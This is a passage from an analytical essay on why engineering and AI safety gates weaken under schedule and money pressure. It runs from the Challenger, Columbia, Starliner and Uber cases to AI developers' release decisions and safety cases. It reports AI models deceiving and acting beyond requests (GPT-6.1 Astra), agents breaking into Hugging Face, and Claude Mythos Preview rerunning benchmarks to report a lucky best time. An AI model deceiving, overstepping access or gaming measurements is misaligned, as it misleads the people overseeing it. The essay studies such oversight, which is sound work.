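The Gujarat trial gives good evidence that pay matters, but a reviewer can depend on a company for things other than money. METR was not paid for its work at Anthropic, yet it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One of its team members had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. If a central fund paid the evaluator, the evaluator would still need the company to grant it access again.

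Outside reviewers vary in how freely they can publish. For METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. By November METR controlled its own conclusions, though the public still couldn't check them against the redacted evidence. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers disclose when they have restricted evidence, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Either arrangement would let a second group check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details.

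No study has compared inside and outside reviewers on the same engineering decisions and then established who was right. Crash records can't easily show who was right, because a release that reviewers refuse never goes on the road, so nobody learns whether it would have been safe. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting known faults in realistic review files. One file for an autonomous van might contain a braking test from an outdated software version, and another might lack any test for closed lanes. Some files should have no planted faults, so that reviewers can't score well by rejecting everything.

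The researchers would randomly assign the files to three groups: the company's own reviewers, outsiders whom the company chooses and pays, and outsiders whom a central fund assigns and pays. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of coming from outside, and comparing the last two would show the effect of who chooses and pays the reviewer, as in Gujarat. If one group finds 60% of the faults and another 80%, each group's files would need to contain about 80 independent faults for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers should also collect the reviewers' private notes to distinguish faults that reviewers missed from those they noticed but left out of their reports.

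## Whether gates hold when schedule and money press

Reviewers make no difference if a project goes ahead despite the faults they find. Organisations under pressure usually keep a gate's meeting and signatures but weaken its conditions. They grant the same waiver until it is routine, let a project meet a condition after the next stage instead of before it, move a limit to fit the result, or ask doubters to prove that the system is unsafe. Three of these four things happened before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle had passed all its formal reviews, but it broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing the seven people aboard.

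### Six waivers in a row

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Each booster came in segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to hold in the burning gas. At ignition the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap, so the first ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second, with the second ring as a backup. In December 1982 NASA stopped counting on the backup and classed the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

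The rings were supposed to come back undamaged, but on several flights hot gas burned into a ring or blew past it. Engineers then cut pieces out of test rings, found that they still sealed, and changed the limit to accept erosion within that margin. When one ring burned a third of the way through, officials called that a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to this reasoning. A bridge beam doesn't have a safety factor of three if it cracks a third of the way through under a load that shouldn't crack it at all.

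In July 1985, after gas got past a booster's first O-ring and began to erode the second, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until the problem was dealt with. The Presidential Commission's 1986 report found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived the constraint six times in a row. His superiors in the launch chain, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, did not know about the constraint or the waivers. They might have learned of the problem from NASA's log of flight anomalies, but the booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log.

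A single waiver records an exception, but by the sixth the condition has effectively been removed without anyone deciding to remove it. The safe flights in between are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If a damaged seal had a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, six flights in a row would still succeed 74% of the time.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the air would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, in January 1985, and that flight also had the worst leak past a first ring. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal. In a conference call that evening, Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

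The engineers' data looked weaker than it was. A flight at 75°F had also leaked, so people on the call doubted that temperature mattered. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the hardware, replied that the cold flight's leak was much worse, but he couldn't quantify the risk. People on the call compared only flights with damage. The Presidential Commission counted all the flights and found O-ring damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because anyone choosing the cutoff between cold and warm has already seen the results. NASA and Thiokol already had all the records needed for this comparison.

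George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had no joint temperature limit for launches and had flown 24 times without one. He objected that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision to recommend launch. Thiokol's reasons were that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen and that the second would seal if the first didn't. NASA had stopped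 counting on the second ring as a backup in 1982.

Lund later explained his change of mind by telling the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Normally Thiokol had to prove that it was ready. Because the evidence was inconclusive, requiring proof of danger to delay, instead of proof of safety to launch, decided the outcome. Feynman observed that the engineers could never have proved that a cold joint would fail, since five of the six joints of this kind held the next morning.

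Mulloy objected to a last-minute limit, and fixing criteria beforehand is usually good practice. Here it worked against the engineers, because nobody had thought to write a temperature limit for the joints. No list of conditions will be complete, so a gate also needs a default for cases outside the tested range. If trials have only shown that the grocery van's brakes work above 5°C, the van should stay in the depot on a frosty morning until somebody shows that they work in those conditions, even if no rule mentions frost.

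The people with the power to stop the launch never heard the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to pass it on. At about 11:30 that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, and didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he wouldn't have launched if he had. That is easy to say afterwards, but the Commission also thought a launch highly unlikely had they known all the facts. (Boeing's regulators were missing important facts about the 737 MAX in much the same way.)

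### Drift or pressure

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management overrode its engineers, at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". The Online Ethics Center also reports that Lund reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own company. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission believed that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to act.

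The sociologist Diane Vaughan thinks this explanation starts too late. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she traces a cycle that ran for years before the conference call. Engineers find damage in a joint, study it, conclude the shuttle can fly safely within a new limit, and write down why. The shuttle flies, and its condition afterwards becomes the baseline for judging the next surprise. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each step is small and follows the rules, so nobody involved feels they are gambling. She argues that the managers also followed the rules on the night before the launch, when the engineers had photographs and a strong suspicion rather than the numbers NASA's culture required.

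The two accounts differ over whether people knew they were doing something wrong. If they did, NASA needed to protect its engineers and discipline its managers. If they didn't, honest replacements would probably have gradually relaxed the limit too, and NASA needed someone from outside the group to compare the current limit with the original.

Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan's account. One of the charts he presented that night gave the reasons for continuing to fly with damaged rings, and he called part of it his "comfort basis" for flying under normal conditions. Pressure on a single evening can't explain why the engineers had accepted the joint for so long. Vaughan's account explains the reversal less well. The engineers had opposed the launch, and their managers approved it half an hour after the customer objected, although the engineers' evidence hadn't changed. Mason testified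 that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, but he had an obvious reason to say so. Also, not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, since Boisjoly had sent Lund a memo about the seals the previous July.

Most plausibly, drift left the gate without a temperature limit and made the waivers routine, and the people who noticed were then overruled under pressure. The delay might have been short, since Thiokol first suggested that evening that they wait until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy seems to have worried more about how a 53°F rule would affect later launches.

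### Conditions put off until later

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after postponing the deadline to find out why foam had broken off a fuel tank. The foam had come off during the launch of the shuttle Atlantis in October 2002 and struck a booster. Managers told the tank's engineers to find the cause but let the next mission fly first, and later moved the deadline to February 2003, after the planned end of Columbia's flight. Foam hit Columbia's wing at launch in January, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven more astronauts. The accident board described heavy pressure to complete a section of the Space Station by 19 February 2004, a date managers had a screensaver counting down to.

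Postponing a condition can be reasonable if the next stage doesn't depend on it. The van's team, for example, can start track tests before the depot has its chargers. But the foam could hit any shuttle that flew before the engineers had an answer. Defence programmes take a similar risk with money when they start with immature technology.

Boeing's Starliner capsule is a more recent case. On its uncrewed flight to the Space Station in 2022, several thrusters shut down, though the capsule still docked. Engineers couldn't inspect them afterwards because the section that carries them burns up during re-entry. In May 2024, before the first flight with astronauts, engineers found a leak of helium, the gas that pushes fuel to the thrusters. NASA and Boeing judged the leak stable, calculated that the capsule could cope with one about a hundred times worse, and launched on 5 June without repairing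 it.

Four more leaks appeared in flight, and five thrusters shut down as the capsule approached the station. For a time it lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. The crew docked after engineers recovered most of the thrusters, but the capsule stayed in space for 93 days on a test planned for 8 to 14.

NASA published its investigation of Starliner's crewed flight test in February 2026. Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural problems among the findings. Qualification testing shows that hardware works in the conditions it will meet, so these gaps mean the readiness reviews approved equipment without some of the evidence a gate should require. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that inquiries into the earlier faults had often stopped before finding the direct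 cause. In a statement reproduced in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), he held NASA partly responsible, saying that Boeing built the capsule but "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space".

The reviewers treated the two faults differently. For the helium leak, they had an explicit analysis with a margin, and the leak they knew about didn't cause the crisis. For the thrusters, they had a flight on which some had failed and the mission had still succeeded. That flight was the best available warning, although it's tempting to count such a success as proof that the backups work. Nobody knew why the thrusters had failed, so nobody could say how many would fail next time.

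Isaacman also said that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, according to Particle.news' *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*. The agency now puts the flight in its most serious class of mishap, alongside the two lost shuttles, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). NASA took about twenty months to classify it this way. As with the O-rings, the classification matters because it affects who investigates and how thoroughly.

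A later gate on the same mission held. In August 2024 NASA decided not to bring the astronauts home in Starliner, although Boeing was confident that the capsule could return them safely. It landed without them in September, undamaged. Its safe landing doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake, just as six safe shuttle flights didn't show that the waivers were right. However, NASA did have an alternative, a SpaceX capsule, which brought the astronauts back the following March.

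### A road test without a safety plan

Challenger and Starliner went through elaborate reviews, whereas Uber's self-driving programme had far fewer checks to weaken. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) 2019 report, the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 110 metres away, more than twice the distance it needed to stop. But its software kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded her previous movements, so it couldn't predict her path. The designers hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

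The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. It had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo's simulations for the investigators suggested that Volvo's braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the event.

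All of this left the safety driver as the main protection, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and weak safety culture as contributing factors. Uber had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and the NTSB found that it hadn't adequately recognised how inattentive people become when they supervise a machine that usually works.

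The second person had helped make the car safe enough to tolerate on a public road. After removing them, the developer should have had to pass the gate between the closed track and the street again, as it would after a major software change. Arizona didn't require this. The NTSB also criticised the state's oversight and recommended that states require developers to submit a safety plan for expert review before testing.

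The Uber crash is weaker evidence than Challenger about schedule pressure, because the NTSB's statement of cause doesn't mention a deadline. It shows more directly what can happen when nobody has to approve a change. After the crash, Uber stopped testing, returned to the roads nine months later with two people in each car, and adopted a formal safety management system.

### The model that OpenAI held back

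In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems team, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

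OpenAI had reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It was issuing models "at breakneck speed", and this one was expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI had strengthened its alignment thresholds in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it seems to have raised its standard before refusing a model that fell short. It had earlier slowed the release of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety testing (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

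The refusal cost the company less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks before, so customers still had a very capable model, and a replacement arrived seven weeks later. A company with nothing else to sell would find it harder to refuse. Cancelling a release also doesn't by itself stop staff from using the cancelled model internally.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it mainly as better and more efficient at professional work. Over these months, OpenAI described safety changes including stronger alignment training, wider monitoring and tighter isolation of its training systems. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier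 reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

To judge whether the new model behaves better, a reader would need to compare the two models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, with the pass marks unchanged, because better procedures don't establish better behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which sounds relevant to one of the earlier model's faults. A good score in that section would be more informative alongside GPT-6.1's score on the same test.

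OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's rules required the model to be better protected but did not require it to be less capable.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but worries that a private company made it. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The same leaders could have released the model. This is a fair objection to relying on the gate in future, although OpenAI did refuse to release the model in this case.

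### When developers rewrite their own thresholds

The Preparedness Framework that contains these rules is a revision of one OpenAI published in December 2023. Under the first version, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk, and could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the four levels to two and replaced the score with a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, and added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

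OpenAI's reasons were partly practical. It wanted to concentrate on severe harms that it could measure, and thought its usage policies were a better way to handle persuasion. Before using the competitor clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

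Critics disliked the changes and how OpenAI presented them. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni called it a mistake to downgrade deception as a risk while models were becoming more persuasive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had narrowed its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models without including this in its list of changes. He thought it was better to drop a promise than to keep it on paper and ignore it, but he wanted OpenAI to disclose the change.

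Adler's complaint is easier to judge than the others because it doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. If a developer lists every change, outsiders can judge whether it has lowered its standards. The competitor clause is more troubling because it lets the least careful company influence everyone else's gates. Anthropic's 2026 argument for separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry has the same weakness. Still, the revised framework later constrained OpenAI, when the Critical threshold led it to tighten its controls on Astra.

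The timing of changes to a gate also matters. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that run its models. About a week later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, welcomed the protections but objected to weakening the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. The narrower standard may well have been more realistic, since insiders are very hard to stop. But when a change comes so close to the decision, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has learned something or is about to fail. A developer that wants people to believe it has learned something should make such changes much earlier.

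### Which gates become public

Most of these cases are public because somebody died or nearly did. Suppose an industry's reviewers examine 100 systems that aren't ready. They stop 80 and pass 20, and five of those 20 cause accidents that lead to an inquiry. If the companies announce two of the 80 refusals, the public hears about five failures and two successes, although reviewers stopped four-fifths of the unready systems. Companies will also tend to announce the refusals that flatter them.

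The record also leaves out gates that failed without causing an accident. Before January 1986 the six waivers had hurt nobody, and if Challenger had launched in mild weather, the public might never have heard of them. Many lucky projects must have had routine waivers and postponed conditions too. So accident reports probably understate how often gates weaken and overstate how often a weakened gate leads to disaster.

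Accident investigations are good evidence of how gates fail under pressure, because investigators could question witnesses under oath and read internal documents. Lund's account of the burden of proof would be hard to get any other way. Estimating how often gates hold would take a complete record of decisions from a group of similar projects, including refusals and waivers. A single project can start by counting how many times in a row it has waived the same condition.

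## How far a team can be trusted to judge itself, and how to make its judgement honest

A team judges itself when it counts its own waivers or tells its managers each week whether the work is on course. Outside reviewers may examine a project at a few major gates, but between gates managers depend on the team's own reports. Researchers have studied such status reports for more than twenty years, mostly in software projects, and have found that they are often wrong and usually too optimistic.

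### How status reports go wrong

The best-known figure comes from a 2007 study by Snow, Keil and Wallace, in which 56 experienced software project managers biased their reports 60% of the time. The managers made a project look better more than twice as often as they made it look worse. These figures appear in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), in which Mark Keil and three colleagues draw on 14 of their own studies. They imply that at least 40% of the reports were too optimistic, but they don't show how large the bias was, so some of those reports may have been only slightly off.

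Managers can also be honestly mistaken. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2002) presents a model that separates error, in which a manager misjudges the status, from bias, in which the manager reports something better than they believe. As an invented example, suppose 100 managers each have a system that isn't ready. Twenty sincerely think theirs is ready, and half of the other 80 know it isn't but say it is, so 60 of the 100 systems reach the gate reported as ready. Without error, that number would fall only to 50, because half the managers would still slant their reports. Without bias, it would fall to 20. In the 2002 model, too, the gap between true and reported status depends heavily on how much managers slant their reports.

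Some of the sincere optimism comes from how people plan. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), people described how a task might go badly, then predicted when they would finish it. Their predictions disregarded the bad scenarios they had just written. So asking the grocery van's team to imagine what could go wrong may do little unless somebody else acts on the answers.

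Researchers call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. In one study by Keil's group, employees were less likely to report a problem if they thought they were to blame for it, and also if they thought there was still time to fix it. An engineer who introduced a fault last week and hopes to repair it before the review meets both conditions, and may be the only person who knows about the fault.

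Project managers also slanted their reports more when the executive receiving them had more power over their careers. They were less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior manager had long championed, and one interviewee called reporting bad news about such a project "career suicide". When the researchers asked members of the Project Management Institute what would affect their willingness to expose a failing project, trust in their supervisor mattered most. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 people who had worked on government systems, found more bias on projects that were large, important and short of controls. Managers of large and important projects therefore have the most reason to check what they are told.

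Leaders can also ignore bad news after they receive it. Keil and colleagues, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review, give the example of HealthCare.gov, the $630 million American health insurance website that failed at its launch on 1 October 2013. Some lawmakers said that Congress had been told as late as September that the project was on track. But outside consultants had given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials reportedly heard about it in April. In a related experiment, people were more likely to ignore bad news if it came from somebody with no official role in reporting it. But many auditors, who do have such a role, told the researchers that executives had played down or ignored their reports.

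Most of this research covers computer projects, where a late warning costs money, and much of it relies on people describing their own behaviour. People may be more forthcoming when a problem is dangerous. Keil's group found that those with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report a defect that could harm others. This is encouraging for driverless vehicle projects, but a gate shouldn't depend on having such a person in the right job.

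### Sixteen answers at Anthropic

A self-assessment can be too reassuring even if everyone involved is honest. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR examined that conclusion in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026.

The model had become too good for most of Anthropic's automated tests. On one suite of research tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 0.6 as evidence that a model couldn't match an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, within three months, better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, with a probability above 50%. The count changed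 twice before it reached the risk report:

| Stage | Yes | No | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| After Anthropic questioned the five again | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Count in the risk report | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Anthropic went back to the five because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company reported that all five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR learned that one of them never directly answered the question again. Anthropic thought this person was "clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no.

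Nobody went back to the 11 who had said no. Following up only with those who said yes can reduce the number of alarming answers but can't increase it. Suppose six of the 16 really thought the model qualified, but two of them misread the question and chose "unlikely", while one sceptic misread it and chose "likely". The first count would be five to 11, as it was. Questioning only the five would correct the sceptic's mistake and leave four, while questioning everyone would give the true figure of six. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

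The form also gave staff no way to express strong confidence. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so somebody who put the chance at 45% gave the same answer as somebody who put it at 1%. The published result would be the same if 16 people put the chance at 45%, which would be alarming, or at 1%, which would be quite reassuring.

METR had smaller complaints about the sample size and the wording. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which may have nudged people towards a low answer. METR was more worried that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had cut their working time by about 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%.

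Anthropic's argument that the model couldn't fully automate research also had a gap, because research could speed up dangerously before that point. Progress might accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and even a perfect survey on replacing researchers wouldn't have ruled this out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a risky field of research. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. The extra evidence came after the model's release, so it couldn't have justified opening the gate in February. METR (2026) had similarly relied on public use when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by the same model.

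Much of this criticism was possible because Anthropic had been open. It published the first answers in the model's system card and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also showed METR the questions and removed nothing from the review.

In April, some weeks after METR had shared its draft criticisms, Anthropic published a survey of 18 staff about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could within three months. This time the company reported the answers without following up with anyone, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

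By August, Anthropic had a test with a stated threshold. The test measures how many already solved internal problems a model can trace to their root cause. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, and its best internal model scored 62.8%. The threshold will be most useful if Anthropic doesn't change it when a model gets close.

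### What a declaration is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability after seeing evidence, makes it possible to compare a team's word with a test result. It multiplies the odds that a system is ready by a ratio, which is how often ready systems produce the evidence divided by how often unready ones do:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | ready) / P(evidence | unready)

Suppose a manager starts with even odds that a team is ready. If 95% of ready teams say "ready" and 60% of unready ones do too, as in the example of the 100 managers, a ready team is about 1.58 times as likely to say it (0.95/0.60). Hearing "ready" therefore raises the odds from 1 to 1.58, a probability of 1.58/2.58, or 61%. The manager has learned very little, because most unready teams say "ready" too.

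Now suppose 95% of ready systems pass a test and only 10% of unready ones do. The ratio is 9.5, and a pass raises the probability to 9.5/10.5, or 90%. The starting point matters as well. If only one system in five is ready when it first reaches the gate, the manager should stay more doubtful:

| Evidence | Chance of readiness, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The team says "ready" | 61% | 28% |
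| The system passes the test | 90% | 70% |
| The team says "not ready" | 11% | 3% |

The last row shows that a manager who hears "not ready" can be fairly sure it is true, because ready teams rarely say that they aren't. A manager who punishes people for saying it will hear this report less often, even though it is the most informative one a team can give.

Whether 90% is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If putting an unready van on the street is 20 times as bad as delaying a ready one, the board should approve the van only when the chance that it is ready exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. The 90% from one passed test is too low. Passing a second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first test's, would raise the probability to 99%.

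### A pass after five tries

Repeating the same test until the van passes, and reporting only the pass, gives the board much weaker evidence than adding a second test. Suppose an unready van has a 20% chance of passing by luck. The chance that it fails five independent tries is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it has a 67% chance of passing at least once. A ready van is almost certain to pass at least once. If the board starts at even odds that the van is ready and sees only the pass, the odds rise to about 1/0.67, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. A pass on the only attempt would have raised the probability to 83%. With the failures hidden, the pass is slightly weaker evidence than the team's word that the van is ready.

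With a full log, the board would reach the opposite conclusion. A ready system that passes 95% of the time will fail four times in a row only once in 160,000 series, while the unready one will do so 41% of the time. Four failures followed by a pass are overwhelming evidence that the system isn't ready, unless someone repaired it between attempts.

The calculation assumes that each try depends partly on luck, such as the weather or noise in a measurement. AI systems can exploit such luck too. Anthropic found an example when somebody asked Claude Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After it had finished optimising, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them openly labelled as a "grind", rerunning identical code to get a better time. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. The new best was roughly two standard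 deviations below the typical time, and if the noise follows a bell curve, three or four runs in 160 should do that well by chance. Anthropic could tell what had happened because it had the model's notes on every run.

Some reruns are legitimate. If a delivery lorry blocks the track halfway through a braking test, the team should discard the run. But before testing starts, it should decide what counts as a spoiled run, and it should keep the spoiled runs in the log. Otherwise it may look for reasons to discard failed runs without checking the passes for the same problems.

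### Remedies and the evidence for them

Each of these faults has a fairly simple remedy, but some remedies have much better evidence behind them than others:

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The team picks a standard that its results meet | Write down the criteria, and the results that would fail them, before testing | Good, from clinical trials |
| The question suggests its own answer | Use neutral wording and offer a full range of answers | Good from surveys in general, but little from gates |
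| The team double-checks only the alarming answers | Follow up every answer in the same way | Arithmetic only |
| The team tests what it expects to work | Bring in testers from outside the project | Good for measurements, weaker for judgements |
| Failed attempts disappear | Log every attempt | Arithmetic only |
| Nobody attacks the argument | Assign a reviewer to find defeaters | Some, from individual reviews |
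| Unclear evidence counts as a pass | Refuse by default | Accident investigations |
| Objections don't reach the decision-maker | Record dissent and answer it in writing | Some, from research on bad news |
| Temporary exceptions become permanent | Give every waiver an expiry date | None beyond common sense |
| Nobody learns whether the gate was right | Score later outcomes against the gate's predictions | Some, from forecasting |

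Large American trials of heart treatments began registering their main outcome in advance around 2000. In 2015 Kaplan and Irvin found that 17 of 30 earlier trials had reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 later ones. Other things changed over the same period, but a fall this large is hard to explain unless some researchers had been choosing their outcome after seeing the data. A van team can guard against doing the same by writing down in May which results would make it refuse the release in July.

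Outside testing can make reporting worse if it consists mostly of questioning the team. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014), another study by Keil's group, describes projects in which teams found an auditor's scrutiny unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the teams even more defensive. The randomised trial in Gujarat depended less on trust because a second group measured the smoke itself. Similarly, a tester who can take the van out on a wet morning doesn't have to rely on its builders to be candid. But only the builders can say which fault worries them most, and they are more likely to tell somebody they trust.

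The outside review of DeepMind's safety case is the best example of reviewers setting out to find defeaters. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed the doubts about every step, and then criticised each other's work. They found real gaps, but no second team reviewed the case in the ordinary way for comparison, so we can't tell how much the method contributed. METR (2025) used a simpler method in its pilot review for Anthropic, asking the company near the start to fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend.

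If somebody on a project already has doubts, the project should give that person the job of finding defeaters. In experiments on group discussion, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that a genuine dissenter prompted better thinking than somebody told to play devil's advocate.

A written record gives dissent official standing, which made people more likely to listen in the research on bad news. The record should go directly to the person who makes the decision. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch argued their case clearly, but the launch director never heard it. Since executives sometimes ignore even official warnings, the decision-maker should have to answer each objection in writing.

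An expiry date on a waiver forces somebody to decide again, although a board can renew a waiver as casually as it granted it. It also helps to name an event that would end the waiver early. The DeepMind reviewers similarly recommended that safety cases state what observed behaviour would invalidate them. DeepMind's case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, but some of those abilities make a product more useful, so the developer was likely to be working to improve them.

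Scoring the gate's predictions requires numbers. In August Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the August report also reclassified a February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was right to revisit the rating, but without a probability attached to "very low", outsiders can't tell how far off it was. The same problem applies to Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk, which it raised from "very low" to "low" that month after several cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,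 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Weather forecasters' probabilities tend to be accurate, probably in part because forecasters find out within a day or so whether they were right. A gate's board can also check its confidence against results, though more slowly. Suppose it recorded 95% confidence that each of 20 releases was free of serious faults, and five turned out to have one. If its confidence had been justified, five or more bad releases would happen only about once in 400 sets of 20, so the board would have good reason to raise its pass marks.

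### Language models as reviewers of safety cases

Looking for defeaters in every step of an argument takes a lot of reading. A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers may end up checking the presentation instead of the argument. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models could help. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, built prompts from the rules, and had four models review cases from healthcare, cars and computing.

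DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real weaknesses. They also made things up and wrote comments too general for a developer to use, so Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

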